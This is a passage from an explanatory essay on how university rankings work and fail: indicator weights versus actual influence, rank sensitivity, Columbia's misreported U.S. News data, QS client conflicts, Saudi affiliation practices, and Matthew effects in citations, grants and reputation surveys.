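| Staff per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
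| Citations per staff member | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

In the Shanghai ranking, some indicators have twice the weight of others, but all six matter about equally. In the Times Higher ranking, the two opinion surveys were supposed to make up half the score but accounted for about 60% of the summed effects. The staff-to-student ratio, the only indicator of teaching, had less than half the importance its weight suggested.

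To sum up the mismatch in one number, Paruolo and colleagues take the largest gap between relative weights and relative main effects:

$$d = \max_i \left| \frac{w_i}{w_1} - \frac{S_i}{S_1} \right|$$

Indicator 1 is the one with the largest weight or, if several tie, the one among them with the largest main effect. A value of 0 would mean that every indicator mattered in proportion to its weight. Shanghai's result was 0.36. Based on the weights, performance per staff member should have mattered half as much as *Nature* and *Science* papers, but it mattered 86% as much. The result for Times Higher was 0.42, because employers' opinion should have mattered a quarter as much as academics' opinion but mattered two thirds as much.

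Paruolo and colleagues conclude that Shanghai was more consistent with its declared aims, but the difference is small. The figure ranges from 0.26 to 0.50 for Shanghai and from 0.29 to 0.55 for Times Higher, depending on how much one smooths the curves behind the main effects. The measure also exaggerates differences in weight, because a main effect depends on the square of a weight. Even among uncorrelated indicators with equal variances, one with half the weight of another has only a quarter of its main effect. This alone could explain the low figure for staff per student, but not the one for employers' opinion, where the error goes the other way.

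These results don't describe the current Times Higher Education table, because the company changed its method after 2009 (Hearn and Robson, 2011, *Irrational numbers*). But the QS ranking still uses all six of the old indicators, with different weights. Ross (2026) says in *Unwinding reputation in the rankings*, an article in QS's own magazine, that QS's academic and employer reputation scores are strongly correlated. By the dean's arithmetic, reputation probably has more influence on the QS ranking than its 45% weight suggests.

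### Why better weights may not exist

Often no sensible weights can correct such a mismatch and give each indicator its intended importance. Suppose two indicators have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8, and the compiler wants the second to matter half as much as the first. Even if the second has zero weight, so that the total consists entirely of the first, the second's squared correlation with the total is still 0.8², or 0.64. To bring its importance down to half, the compiler would have to give it a negative weight, and universities would then lose points for doing well on it.

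Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights needed to give each indicator its stated importance, assuming linear relationships. Both university rankings would have needed some negative weights. In the Shanghai ranking, the correlations between indicators range from 0.48 to 0.87, so each indicator carries a good deal of information about the others. The United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index was a more extreme case. It gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and income 33%, but their main effects were nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.84. Paruolo and colleagues write that when indicators agree this closely, the weights are "little more than cosmetic".

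A university can still use the nominal weights to work out what it would gain by improving. Ten more points for papers in *Nature* and *Science* add about two points to its Shanghai total, however the indicators correlate. But the weights don't measure importance, so Paruolo and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that compilers stop presenting them as if they did and publish the main effects. This seems the easiest remedy to adopt, since it doesn't change the score.

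### How far the ranks move

Main effects describe a ranking as it is. A sensitivity analysis asks how it would look if the compiler had made other defensible choices. Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011), in *Rickety numbers*, recomputed the same two 2008 rankings many times, varying three things:

- **Indicators:** all six, or all but one.
- **Weights:** the published ones, equal ones, ones from factor analysis (which derives them from the correlations), or ones from data envelopment analysis (which gives each university the weights that suit it best).
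- **Formula:** adding, multiplying, or a Borda count, which awards points for a university's position on each indicator.

The percentages they report suggest that they used 70 combinations for each ranking. For every university, they found the median rank across these combinations, with a 99% interval. The published rank fell outside this interval for 54 of 503 universities in the Shanghai ranking and 250 of 400 in the Times Higher ranking.

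Harvard, Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge and MIT, the top five in the Shanghai ranking, each stayed there in at least 74% of the scenarios. Lower down, the University of California, San Francisco, officially 18th, ranked anywhere from sixth to 100th, depending on the scenario. One likely reason is its score of 0 for alumni prizes, which sharply lowers its overall score in scenarios that multiply the individual scores together.

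In the Times Higher ranking, even the top positions were unstable. Harvard was officially first but made the top five in only 44% of scenarios, while Imperial College London, officially sixth, did so in 74%. MIT was ninth, with a plausible range from fourth to 35th. Saisana and colleagues concluded that neither ranking supports conclusions about single universities or countries, though comparisons between large regions such as Europe and the United States were more robust.

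The Shanghai ranking's apparent much greater robustness here depends on which universities are examined. In their earlier study, Saisana and D'Hombres looked at 88 universities near the top of both 2007 tables. The published rank did not match the scenarios for 33 of them in the Shanghai ranking and 26 in the Times Higher ranking. They also combined all twelve indicators into a single ranking and ran 130 scenarios on it. About 50 of the 88 universities moved so much that Saisana and D'Hombres could not give them a meaningful rank.

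The percentages depend on which scenarios the analysts included, so they are not probabilities. If Harvard makes the top five in 44% of scenarios, that doesn't mean it has a 44% chance of belonging there. Some scenarios are more reasonable than others. Dropping an indicator changes what the ranking measures, and few people would defend letting each university use its own best weights. The scenarios also left out the small weights inside the indicators, such as the discount on old prizes, so they may understate how far ranks can move.

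Another test is to search directly for weights that produce a desired result. Dasdan, Van Lare and Zivaljevic (2020), in *How Reliable are University Rankings?*, did this with 1995 data on 609 American universities and eleven indicators. They found that many of the universities, though not all, could be ranked first under some set of weights, and the search took seconds on an ordinary laptop. This test is harsher than recomputing a ranking under a list of standard methods, and it is suitable when the compiler has a stake in who wins.

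Times Higher Education now gives exact ranks to the top 300 universities, up from 200 a year earlier. It puts the rest in bands because the differences between their scores are not statistically significant. But significance tests deal with chance variation, and a statistically significant gap can still disappear under an equally reasonable formula.

### When the leader moves, others change places

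Billaut and colleagues object to the Shanghai formula because it changes its scales every year without adjusting the weights. The scales change because the best university on each indicator always gets 100. A weight makes sense only together with a scale. If a score includes a length in metres and the compiler switches to kilometres, the weight on length has to be 1,000 times as large to keep the same effect.

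Their invented example has eight institutions and two equally weighted indicators. Institution H leads on both. It then raises its value on the second indicator from 500 to 700, and nobody else changes. Four of the eight are enough to show the effect:

| Institution | Indicator 1 | Indicator 2 | Score and rank before | Score and rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2,000 | 500, then 700 | 100.0 (1st) | 100.0 (1st) |
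| A | 160 | 435 | 47.5 (2nd) | 35.1 (8th) |
| D | 880 | 240 | 46.0 (5th) | 39.1 (5th) |
| G | 1,600 | 45 | 44.5 (8th) | 43.2 (2nd) |

H's improvement reverses the order of the other seven institutions. It lowers the value of each unit of the second indicator from 1/500 to 1/700 of the full score, so institutions that relied on that indicator lose the most.

Such a complete reversal needs unusual data. Among the seven, those that do better on one indicator always do worse on the other, whereas universities that do well on one Shanghai indicator tend to do well on the others. But smaller changes are possible. In 2026 Zhejiang University had the highest score for indexed papers. If it had published 10% more and nothing else had changed, Tsinghua would have dropped from 18th to 19th, swapping places with a Swiss university that relies less on the number of its papers. One place is a small change,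 but neither university would have done anything to cause it. In AI, where the best results can improve greatly within months, a score scaled to the current leader would have this problem more often.

Billaut and colleagues also object to adding totals to averages. Five of the Shanghai indicators grow with the size of the university, and the sixth is calculated per member of staff. They compare combining these to ranking countries by a weighted average of national income and income per person. That average has no clear meaning, although each figure is useful separately.

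### Auditing a composite

The OECD and Joint Research Centre handbook tries to prevent such faults with its ten steps:

1. Define the concept and its parts.
2. Select the indicators.
3. Fill in missing data.
4. Study how the indicators correlate.
5. Put them on a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
7. Test how the ranks respond to other choices.
8. Go back to the indicators to see what drives the total.
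9. Compare the result with other measures.
10. Present it clearly.

The way a ranking handles missing data can also change a university's position. When ShanghaiRanking can't get staff numbers for a country, it gives every university there the average for the world's top 1,000, which helps those with more staff than that. Times Higher Education replaces missing values with what it calls a conservative estimate, so that a university neither gets a zero nor benefits from withholding data.

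An outsider can carry out much of the seventh and eighth steps as an audit, using the methods described above. Saisana and D'Hombres recommend that every university ranking include a robustness analysis and a range of ranks for each university. In 2025 Barari and colleagues were still asking compilers to publish confidence intervals or sort universities into tiers.

Audits sometimes lead to better scores. Paruolo and colleagues found that two equally weighted components of the Sustainable Society Index had main effects of 0.64 and 0.06. They discussed their results with the index's makers and thought the next edition was considerably improved. The Joint Research Centre found that the two objectives of the 2012 Environmental Performance Index, weighted 30% and 70%, had fairly balanced influence, but that the forestry and marine components were "silent", with almost no effect on the result.

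The first step is much harder to audit. Barari and colleagues found that none of the three university rankings clearly defines what it measures. The Shanghai compilers claim to list the world's "top" universities but don't say what the universities are top at. Their formula counts alumni prizes as a measure of quality of education, but a laureate may have graduated decades ago, and recalculating the scores can't show whether prizes are evidence of good teaching today. Billaut and colleagues compare the compilers to a student who has to rank countries by wealth and builds a complex model without asking what wealth is. They think both deserve a poor mark.

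A ranking can pass a robustness test because of a flaw in its concept. The Shanghai indicators have an average correlation of 0.68, against 0.24 for the old Times Higher ones, and the more strongly indicators correlate, the less their weights matter. But one reason the Shanghai indicators correlate is that most of them count things that large universities have more of. So when Saisana and D'Hombres propose to keep revising the indicators until the ranks are stable, they risk ending up with a reliable measure of size or prestige. The two rankings also seem to count different things as research output. Researchers writing for Wonkhe, a British higher education site, found that the output part of the Shanghai ranking correlated better with the reputation part of the Times Higher ranking than with the Times Higher output part.

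The Shanghai compilers have a partial defence. They set out to compare Chinese universities with the world's leading research universities, and for that purpose it is reasonable to count elite research and to favour large universities. Students and ministers later used the table for other purposes. A student choosing where to study physics needs to know about the teaching, and the Shanghai ranking contains almost no evidence about that, however its indicators are weighted.

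## Misreported data, paying clients and secondary affiliations in university rankings

A sensitivity analysis takes the underlying data as given, so it can't show whether a university supplied false figures or whether the compiler favors universities that pay it. False figures, favoritism and careful use of the compiler's own rules can all raise a university's rank without making the university any better.

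False reporting, permitted optimisation and conflicts of interest need different remedies. False reporting means submitting figures that misstate the facts or break the compiler's instructions, and checks and penalties can deter it. Permitted optimisation means raising an indicator within the rules while quality stays the same. There is nothing to punish, so the compiler has to change the rules. A conflict of interest arises when the compiler earns money from the universities it ranks, and it can bias a ranking even if everyone involved is honest. Disclosure helps, as does separating the staff who sell services from those who judge the data.

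### Columbia's climb to second place

U.S. News & World Report publishes the best-known ranking of American universities. Columbia University entered it in 18th place in 1988 and reached second in the 2022 edition, tied with Harvard and MIT behind Princeton. Universities themselves report most of the data used in the score. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*, Michael Thaddeus (2022) compared his own university's figures with other records.

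Thaddeus started with class size, which counted for 8% of the ranking score. Columbia reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, the highest share of any university in the top 100. Most leading universities publish a Common Data Set, a standard form that includes a breakdown of class sizes, but Columbia kept its own private. So he used the online course directory, which gives the enrolment in every class, to build a spreadsheet for the two autumn semesters on which the 2022 ranking was based.

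Only classes with at least one undergraduate should count, and the directory doesn't identify them. Thaddeus could safely include 3,798 lower-level classes, but 939 graduate classes were doubtful. The share of small classes was 62.7% without the doubtful ones and 66.9% with all of them. Even if undergraduates had taken every small graduate class and no large ones, the share would have been only 69.1%.

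He found discrepancies in other indicators too:

| Indicator | Weight | Figure behind the ranking | Thaddeus's figure from other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | Part of 8% | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | Part of 8% | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | At most 96% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
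| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | 8 to 11 |
| Spending on instruction | Part of 10% | $3.1 billion | $2.1 billion |

The degree figure could not be right, because Columbia's bulletin listed 66 full-time faculty without such a degree. One of them was the novelist Orhan Pamuk, a Nobel laureate, so a university could raise this indicator by replacing him with someone less distinguished who had the degree. The figure for full-time staff is harder to explain, because Columbia told U.S. News that it had 173 part-time faculty outside medicine but told the government that it had 1,662.

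The spending figure is less clear-cut. Thaddeus found that Columbia had reported more instructional spending to the government than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements for the same year showed about $1 billion less for instruction. They also showed $1.2 billion for patient care, a category missing from the government report. The totals in the two accounts were identical, so Columbia had apparently counted much of its patient care spending as instruction. This helped Columbia, because U.S. News discounted research spending but not instructional spending. Thaddeus accepts that the two accounts may follow different accounting rules, but New York University kept patient care out of its instruction figure.

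Other advantages came from the rules themselves, or from loose readings of them. Columbia left graduate students out of its student-faculty ratio, contrary to the guidelines, but all top ten universities appeared to do the same. U.S. News also excluded transfer students from graduation rates, and they made up over 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates. Among students who entered in 2012–13, 96% of non-transfers graduated within six years, compared with 85% of transfers. If transfers had been counted, Columbia's rate would have been 92%, and the university would have fallen from sixth to 26th on that indicator. An audit would not have changed its graduation-rate ranking, since the data were accurate.

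The class-size indicator also has a loophole, because it counts classes rather than students. Thaddeus imagines a university with 90 classes of 5 students and 10 classes of 500. It could truthfully report that 90% of its classes are small, even though 92% of the places are in the classes of 500.

### What happened to Columbia

Columbia did not submit data to U.S. News for the next edition. In September 2022 it published two Common Data Sets and conceded, in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022), that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class size and faculty degrees. The new figures were 57% for classes with under 20 students and 95.3% for faculty degrees. The class figure was lower than Thaddeus's estimate, though it was for a later semester and he had found that classes were growing. An innocent explanation is possible, because another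 17% of classes had between 20 and 24 students and sloppy counting near the cut-off could have made a large difference. But the discrepancies Thaddeus found in class size and faculty data all favoured Columbia.

U.S. News then ranked Columbia 18th, but the 16-place drop doesn't show how much the false data had raised its rank. According to BestColleges' *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking*, universities that submit no data usually rank well below what their reputations suggest, and U.S. News is secretive about how it scores them. In Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky high value* (2022), Thaddeus called it "ridiculous" to conclude from the new rank that Columbia was worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley.

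Students sued Columbia, arguing that the false data had enticed them to enrol. The university agreed to pay $9 million, subject to a judge's approval (Reuters, *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit over US News*, 2025). If all of the roughly 22,000 eligible former students applied, each would receive about $273 (TaxProf Blog, *Columbia settles class action lawsuit over its submission of incorrect data*, 2025), a small amount compared with the tuition they had paid.

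A court also sentenced Moshe Porat, a former dean of Temple University's business school, to 14 months in prison for wire fraud after he submitted false data to U.S. News, according to BestColleges' *Columbia Faces Class-Action Lawsuits Amid Rankings Scandal*. But punishment depends on someone noticing the false data. Thaddeus could check Columbia only because it had published its course directory, and he examined no other university in the same detail. Routine checks would also catch honest mistakes. Bahram Bekhradnia, president of the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, recalled hearing of someone who had reported a university's income in dirhams instead of dollars, inflating it several times over.

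### QS and its Russian clients

QS sells consulting, advertising and data to the universities it ranks. Rankers do not disclose their clients, but Russian universities have to publish their large contracts. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used these records to study the 28 Russian universities in the 2021 QS ranking. Inside Higher Ed, an American news site, reported that 22 of them had spent about $2.9 million on QS-related services over eight years.

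Chirikov compared the universities that had at least five contracts with the rest. Between 2016 and 2021 these frequent clients rose by 191 places on average, and the others by 74. This could simply mean that ambitious universities both improve faster and buy more consulting. To allow for that, he checked how the same two groups had moved in the Times Higher Education ranking, which uses similar indicators and whose publisher had fewer contracts with Russian universities. His estimate is a difference between two differences:

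$$\text{effect} = (\Delta_{F}^{QS} - \Delta_{O}^{QS}) - (\Delta_{F}^{THE} - \Delta_{O}^{THE})$$

Here $\Delta$ is a group's average improvement in a ranking, $F$ stands for the frequent clients and $O$ for the others. If frequent clients had really improved faster, they should have gained in both rankings, and the subtraction would cancel out that gain. The estimated effect was 0.75 standard deviations, or about 140 places. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.42 standard deviations, or very roughly 15 to 265 places, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

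He also looked at the ratio of staff to students, which then made up 20% of the QS score. Frequent clients gained about 14 points out of 100 on this indicator, and the others gained nothing. Ratios from Times Higher Education and the Russian ministry showed no significant difference between the groups. This result is weaker, because the confidence intervals for the estimated effect include zero, but it suggests how a bias might work. Universities supply the staff and student numbers, the definitions leave room for interpretation, and QS decides whether to accept the numbers. In The PIE News' *Study finds link between uni rankings and QS contracts* (2021), Chirikov suggested that rankers may unconsciously treat data from frequent clients more favourably.

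QS rejected the suggestion of bias. A spokeswoman told Inside Higher Ed that its consulting contracts state that the work has "no direct relation to inclusion or improvement in any international rankings". Its chief marketing officer told The PIE News that the rankings team was "functionally independent" and that QS published its methods. These safeguards are relevant, but they don't let an outsider check how QS treated a particular client's data.

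Chirikov argued that a hidden trait of the frequent clients, such as pushy leadership, would have raised their scores with Times Higher Education as well. This argument doesn't rule out that some universities concentrated on QS. A university that buys advice on the QS indicators may learn to report its staff numbers in the most favourable way QS allows. It would then rise in the QS ranking but not in the Times Higher Education ranking, even if QS treated clients and non-clients alike. That would be permitted optimisation, or false reporting if the numbers were wrong, but not favouritism. Causation could also run the other way, since a university already rising in the QS ranking has more reason to advertise with QS. The study can't separate these explanations because it covers only 28 universities and uses estimated starting ranks for some of them. QS's records of which data it questioned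 or rejected would help.

A second study, by Jacqmin, found a similar correlation for Times Higher Education. Universities that advertised in the company's magazine tended to rise in its ranking, but the study's design could not establish the cause either. The PIE News' *Reconsider use of global rankings with conflicts of interest* (2021) covered both studies.

Publishing client lists would let others repeat the test on a larger sample, which is a good reason to do it even without proof of favouritism. An AI testing firm that sold services to the companies whose models it ranked would have the same reason to publish its client list. A compiler can also reduce the room for bias by using data that its clients don't supply. The Shanghai ranking does this, but universities still found a way to influence its data.

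### Highly cited researchers with two employers

A fifth of the Shanghai score depends on Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers, about 7,000 people who have each published several papers among the most cited 1%. Clarivate surveys them to confirm their primary and any secondary affiliations. A university gains points for every highly cited researcher who names it as their primary affiliation, but it can't gain Nobel points by hiring someone who has already won the prize.

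In 2011 the journal *Science* reported that Saudi universities had been paying eminent foreign scientists to list them as a second affiliation and make short visits (Pesquisa FAPESP, *Saudi universities suffer from purge of list of highly cited researchers*). A 2014 count of both primary and secondary affiliations on the highly cited list put King Abdulaziz University second in the world, behind the whole University of California system (Times Higher Education, *Secondary affiliations lift King Abdulaziz University in rankings*). The compilers of the Shanghai ranking then stopped counting secondary affiliations.

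The rule change altered the practice but didn't end it. *The affiliation game of Saudi Arabian higher education & research institutions* (SIRIS Academic, 2023) found that secondary affiliations with Saudi institutions fell from 129 in 2014 to 10 in 2020, while primary ones rose from 27 in 2014 to 109 in 2022. Buying secondary affiliations had been a dubious but permitted way to improve a university's ranking. Once only primary affiliations counted, a scientist who still worked mainly in Spain or China had to falsely list the Saudi university as their primary affiliation to earn it any points.

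Many researchers legitimately have two employers, but the Saudi pattern was unusual. In 2022, 75% of the highly cited researchers with a Saudi primary affiliation also had a foreign one, compared with 0% to 13% in the other countries that SIRIS examined. SIRIS traced the histories of 139 such researchers and found that 49% had originally named a foreign institution as their main employer and later listed it second. Another 42% had named a Saudi university as their main employer from the start, and it's impossible to tell from the list alone whether they really worked there.

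The best-known case is Rafael Luque, a chemist at the University of Córdoba in Spain who had named King Saud University as his primary affiliation since 2019. Córdoba suspended him without pay, reportedly for 13 years. According to Chemistry World, Luque said this was for taking positions elsewhere without permission. He claimed Córdoba would fall 300 places without him, but he had been earning it no points on this indicator because he listed King Saud first. SIRIS Academic's *The affiliation game between Spanish and Saudi Arabian higher education* (2023) estimates that Córdoba, then around 840th, would have been around 690th if he had listed it as his primary affiliation. One researcher could make that much difference because universities at that level have few highly cited researchers and differ little in score.

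Journalists reported payments of up to €70,000 a year (Ansede, 2024, *Dozens of the world’s most cited scientists stop falsely claiming to work*). King Saud University emailed professors in the Netherlands, saying it wanted to increase its "global visibility" (NL Times, 2023, *University in Saudi Arabia woos top scientists at Dutch universities*). Spain's state research agency dismissed a senior official, Francisco Tomás Barberán, who had declared Taif University his main workplace while doing his research in Murcia (El País, 2023).

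### The fall after 2022

The number of highly cited researchers with a Saudi primary affiliation fell from 109 in 2022 to 76 in 2023. By 2025 it was about 27, the same as in 2014. The 2025 figure is an estimate based on a statement by the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST, 2025) that its 16 highly cited researchers made up 59% of the Saudi total.

It is hard to tell which response mattered most. SIRIS Academic's *A turning point for Saudi Arabian affiliations* reports that 13 of the researchers who left the Saudi group in 2023 had switched to another country, while 52 were no longer on the list. Clarivate may have excluded those 52, their citations may have fallen short, or they may have asked not to appear. Publicity and the threat of punishment probably had some effect. The number of researchers with a Saudi primary and a Spanish secondary affiliation fell from 11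 to zero in the year of the Spanish scandal, while the number with a Chinese secondary affiliation fell only from 12 to 7.

Some of the doubtful affiliations were visible in Clarivate's list, which in 2022 marked 44 of the Saudi entries as research fellowships rather than main jobs. According to SIRIS Academic, the Shanghai compilers counted them anyway. Universities can report entries that look wrong, but Clarivate requires the researcher to request the correction and does not change affiliations on past lists.

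Clarivate's screening excluded about 300 candidates from the list in 2021, or 4.5%, and about 2,000 in 2024, or 23%. Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* puts the 2025 figure at about 2,400. Most of these exclusions are probably unrelated to Saudi Arabia, because the screens also cover problems such as implausibly high output and anomalous citations. A Clarivate representative told Retraction Watch, in *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers*, that the company had to "guard against gaming of these indicators". The list began as a count of citations, but it now depends heavily on Clarivate's judgement about whose citations to trust.

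Lokman Meho of the American University of Beirut introduced the Research Integrity Risk Index in 2025. It flags universities with many retracted papers or many papers in journals that citation databases have dropped. Those are useful warning signs, but neither would reveal a false affiliation on a sound paper.

### Responses that improved something

Some responses to rankings did improve real practice. Columbia's applicants can now see a breakdown of its class sizes, and an outside consultancy reviewed how the university compiled the data. These changes improved the information about classes, although the classes did not get smaller.

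KAUST shows that a Saudi university can do well on the same indicator with researchers who actually work there. Of its 16 highly cited researchers in 2025, 15 were among its own 185 faculty. In 2023, when King Abdulaziz University fell from 31 such researchers to 12, KAUST rose from 15 to 18. Recruiting highly cited researchers may mostly move good research from one university to another, but it does benefit students and colleagues at the new university.

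From 2013, a Russian government programme tried to improve 21 universities by giving them extra money, up to a fifth of their budgets, and tying later funding to their progress in global rankings. It aimed to have five universities in the top 100 by 2020, but only one was in the top 100 of the 2021 QS ranking. Some evidence suggests that the programme improved research and made the universities more international, though the money might have done that without a ranking target. The target also led universities to set up "ranking relations" offices and buy services from the rankers.

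## Duplicate papers and reputation surveys: how past rank raises future rank

A ranking can mislead even if everyone reports honestly and its compilers have no favourites. People tend to cite, fund and praise those they already think highly of, so if a ranking counts citations, funding or praise, a high rank early on can lead to a high rank later.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) relied largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who told her that famous scientists get too much credit for joint papers and for discoveries that an unknown scientist also made independently. One physicist recalled being irritated as a young man when a famous colleague got all the credit for something they had both worked out, and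 said he was now probably getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton trusted this testimony because it came from people who had benefited from the effect. He also thought the effect was useful because a well-known name draws attention to a new finding, and scientists read only a small share of what is published. By one estimate, a chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals.

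Evidence for a Matthew effect has to show that work of equal quality receives different recognition. Showing that successful scientists go on to have more success isn't enough, because they may simply be better. Interviews can't show how large the effect is.

### The same paper in two journals

Some authors publish the same paper twice, which is ethically doubtful but useful for this purpose. In *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, Larivière and Gingras (2009) searched the Web of Science, a large citation database, for papers in different journals with exactly the same title, first author and number of references. They found 4,918 pairs, 4,532 of which were in journals with different impact factors.

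| | Journal with higher factor | Journal with lower factor |
|---|---|---|
| Average impact factor | 1.11 | 0.47 |
| Average citations per paper | 11.9 | 6.33 |
| Citations relative to the field's average | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| Papers never cited | 30.5% | 41.1% |

The copy in the higher-ranked journal received 88% more citations on average, or 65% more after adjusting for field. It received more citations than the other copy in 44% of pairs and fewer in 22%. The rest were ties, mostly because nobody had cited either copy. In physics, the copy in the higher-ranked journal averaged 10.0 citations and the other averaged 3.6, while in mathematics, which had only 74 pairs, both averaged about 5.

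Part of the gap may have other causes. Larivière and Gingras matched titles and reference counts, not texts, so some pairs may not be identical, and authors may have sent the fuller version to the better journal. Also, someone who cites the work will usually cite only one copy, so each citation the copy in the better journal gains may be one the other copy loses. This makes the gap larger than what a single paper would gain by moving to the better journal.

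The experiment also can't separate the effect of the impact factor from the effects of a journal's other traits. Readers may trust a journal because its impact factor is high, or more of them may have a subscription. Both advantages would be unrelated to the paper's quality, but only the first would go away if people stopped looking at impact factors.

Duplicates are also unusual papers. A companion study, *On the prevalence and scientific impact of duplicate publications* (Larivière and Gingras, 2009), found that they make up about one paper in 2,000 and mostly appear in journals with below-average impact factors for their field. Comparisons of duplicates are good evidence that a journal affects citations, but they don't show how many citations *Nature* would add to a typical paper.

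### Just above and just below the funding line

Another way to compare people of equal quality is to look at near-ties. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs early-career grants of €250,000. Committees score the applicants, and everyone above a cut-off gets a grant. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same scores, so luck largely decides who wins among them. If their later careers differ sharply, the grant is the likely cause. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

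Not counting the first grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money over the next eight years as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%). Yet the grant did not visibly increase their publications or citations.

Bol and colleagues proposed that reviewers think better of people who have already won and that people who have lost are less likely to try again. They also accepted that the first grant may have given winners time to write a better second proposal. Because a grant provides resources as well as recognition, this is a less pure test of the effect of recognition than the duplicate papers.

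Two researchers at the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, Ruesink and Non (2019), in *Geen bewijs voor selectiebias bij Vidi-toekenning na correctie voor zelfselectie* ("No evidence of selection bias"), reanalysed the data to separate the causes. Their counts give these percentages for the mid-career grant, the next step in the programme:

| Place in the early-career competition | Applied for mid-career grant | Won it, out of everyone | Won it, out of those who applied |
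|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 below the line | 31% | 12% | 40% |
| 3 or 4 below | 39% | 11% | 28% |
| 1 or 2 below | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 1 or 2 above | 59% | 25% | 43% |
| 3 or 4 above | 62% | 22% | 36% |
| 5 or 6 above | 69% | 27% | 39% |

Among those who applied, narrow winners succeeded far more often than narrow losers, which could be a sign of favouritism, but applicants who had missed the first grant by five or six places did almost as well as the narrow winners. Ruesink and Non concluded that the data can't establish whether reviewers are biased. They also concluded that the losers' reluctance to apply is the main cause of the gap, and perhaps the only one.

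"Perhaps the only one" seems too strong. If narrow losers had applied as often as narrow winners and kept their 25% success rate, 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, which closes only about a third of the gap. The rest could be favouritism, better proposals or noise. The awkward 40% in the top row comes from only 43 applicants.

In a much larger study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) analysed 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Reviewers gave earlier winners no better scores, which supports Ruesink and Non. Near the funding line, 20% of winners and 18% of losers won a later grant, a gap that chance could explain. Using a statistical model of all the applications, they estimated that 36% of average applicants would apply again within five years if they had won, and 29% if they had lost.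 The study tracked each applicant within only one funder, so it may count people who applied elsewhere as having given up. Still, there is now better evidence that early losers withdraw than that reviewers favour early winners.

### What survey respondents can know

Reputation surveys make up 33% of a university's Times Higher Education score and 45% of its QS score. Times Higher Education invites only published scholars to its survey and doesn't accept names from universities. Its 2025 survey had more than 53,000 respondents from 179 countries, according to *Global Academic Reputation Survey 2026 launching soon* (2025). Each could name up to 15 universities as the best for research in their field and up to 15 for teaching. QS lets each university propose up to 400 respondents, but its *Academic and Employer Survey Guidelines* bar academics from choosing their own institution.

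These rules affect who votes, but not how much the voters know. Waltman, Calero-Medina and colleagues (2012), who compile a rival ranking without a survey, point out in *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* that most academics know the real quality of only a few universities. They judge the others by hearsay and a public image that rankings help to create. A chemist may have a fair idea of which departments publish good chemistry, but has probably never watched anyone teach at most of them.

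The compilers partly agree. QS warns universities on its *Academic Reputation* page that reputation "changes slowly and may reflect historical visibility". Times Higher Education acknowledges in the methodology for its *World Reputation Rankings 2025* (2025) that "super-brands" dominate when people can name any university they like. It now bases 20% of the score on a different question, in which respondents rank five preselected universities, so that they at least consider some less famous ones.

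### Does a published rank change opinion?

A published rank gives people a starting point for judging an unfamiliar university. Psychologists call the bias toward such a starting point anchoring. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People guessed 45% on average after the wheel stopped at 65, and 25% after it stopped at 10.

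Bowman and Bastedo (2010), in *Anchoring effects in world university rankings*, looked for anchoring in the first three editions of the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, from 2004 to 2006. Academics answered the first survey before the ranking existed, so the two could test whether universities that ranked high in 2004 then gained reputation relative to others that had started with the same reputation.

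Bowman and Bastedo studied the rankings and reputations of 197 universities. A rank one standard deviation better in 2004 was associated with a reputation 0.35 standard deviations higher in 2005 and 0.20 higher in 2006. But the 2005 ranking had almost no relation to changes in reputation the year after (0.01). They concluded that the first list had set people's opinions and later lists added little.

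The 2004 ranking could have predicted the next survey's results even if no respondent had read it, and Bowman and Bastedo's analysis doesn't rule this out. The first survey may have been a noisy measure of what academics thought. The ranking also used citations and other data, so it could have been a better guide to a university's standing than the survey alone. Bowman and Bastedo also reconstructed some of the yearly reputation scores. The published 2005 score pooled two surveys, so if a university had 70 in 2004 and 75 in 2005, they inferred that the new respondents had given it 80. This doubles any error in the pooled score.

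American evidence is similar. *U.S. News & World Report College Rankings* (Bastedo and Bowman, 2010) found that published ranks affected how senior administrators later rated other colleges, even after allowing for changes in quality and for earlier ratings. This effect, too, appeared only in the ranking's early years. *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report’s Law School Rankings?* (Stake and Alexeev) found signs of an "echo effect" among law professors and practising lawyers, particularly for lower-ranked schools, which respondents probably know less about.

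U.S. News told Inside Higher Ed that it believed its peer assessments were "measuring something valuable", and they may well be. Reputation scores correlate strongly with other indicators, and reputations would be expected to stay stable if universities change slowly. But the same correlation would appear if people formed their opinions by reading the rankings.

### When the loop settles

If a published rank changes opinion, the next survey records the change, the compiler includes the survey result in the score, and the score determines the next rank. Whether an undeserved lead lasts depends on what else affects the opinions and the score.

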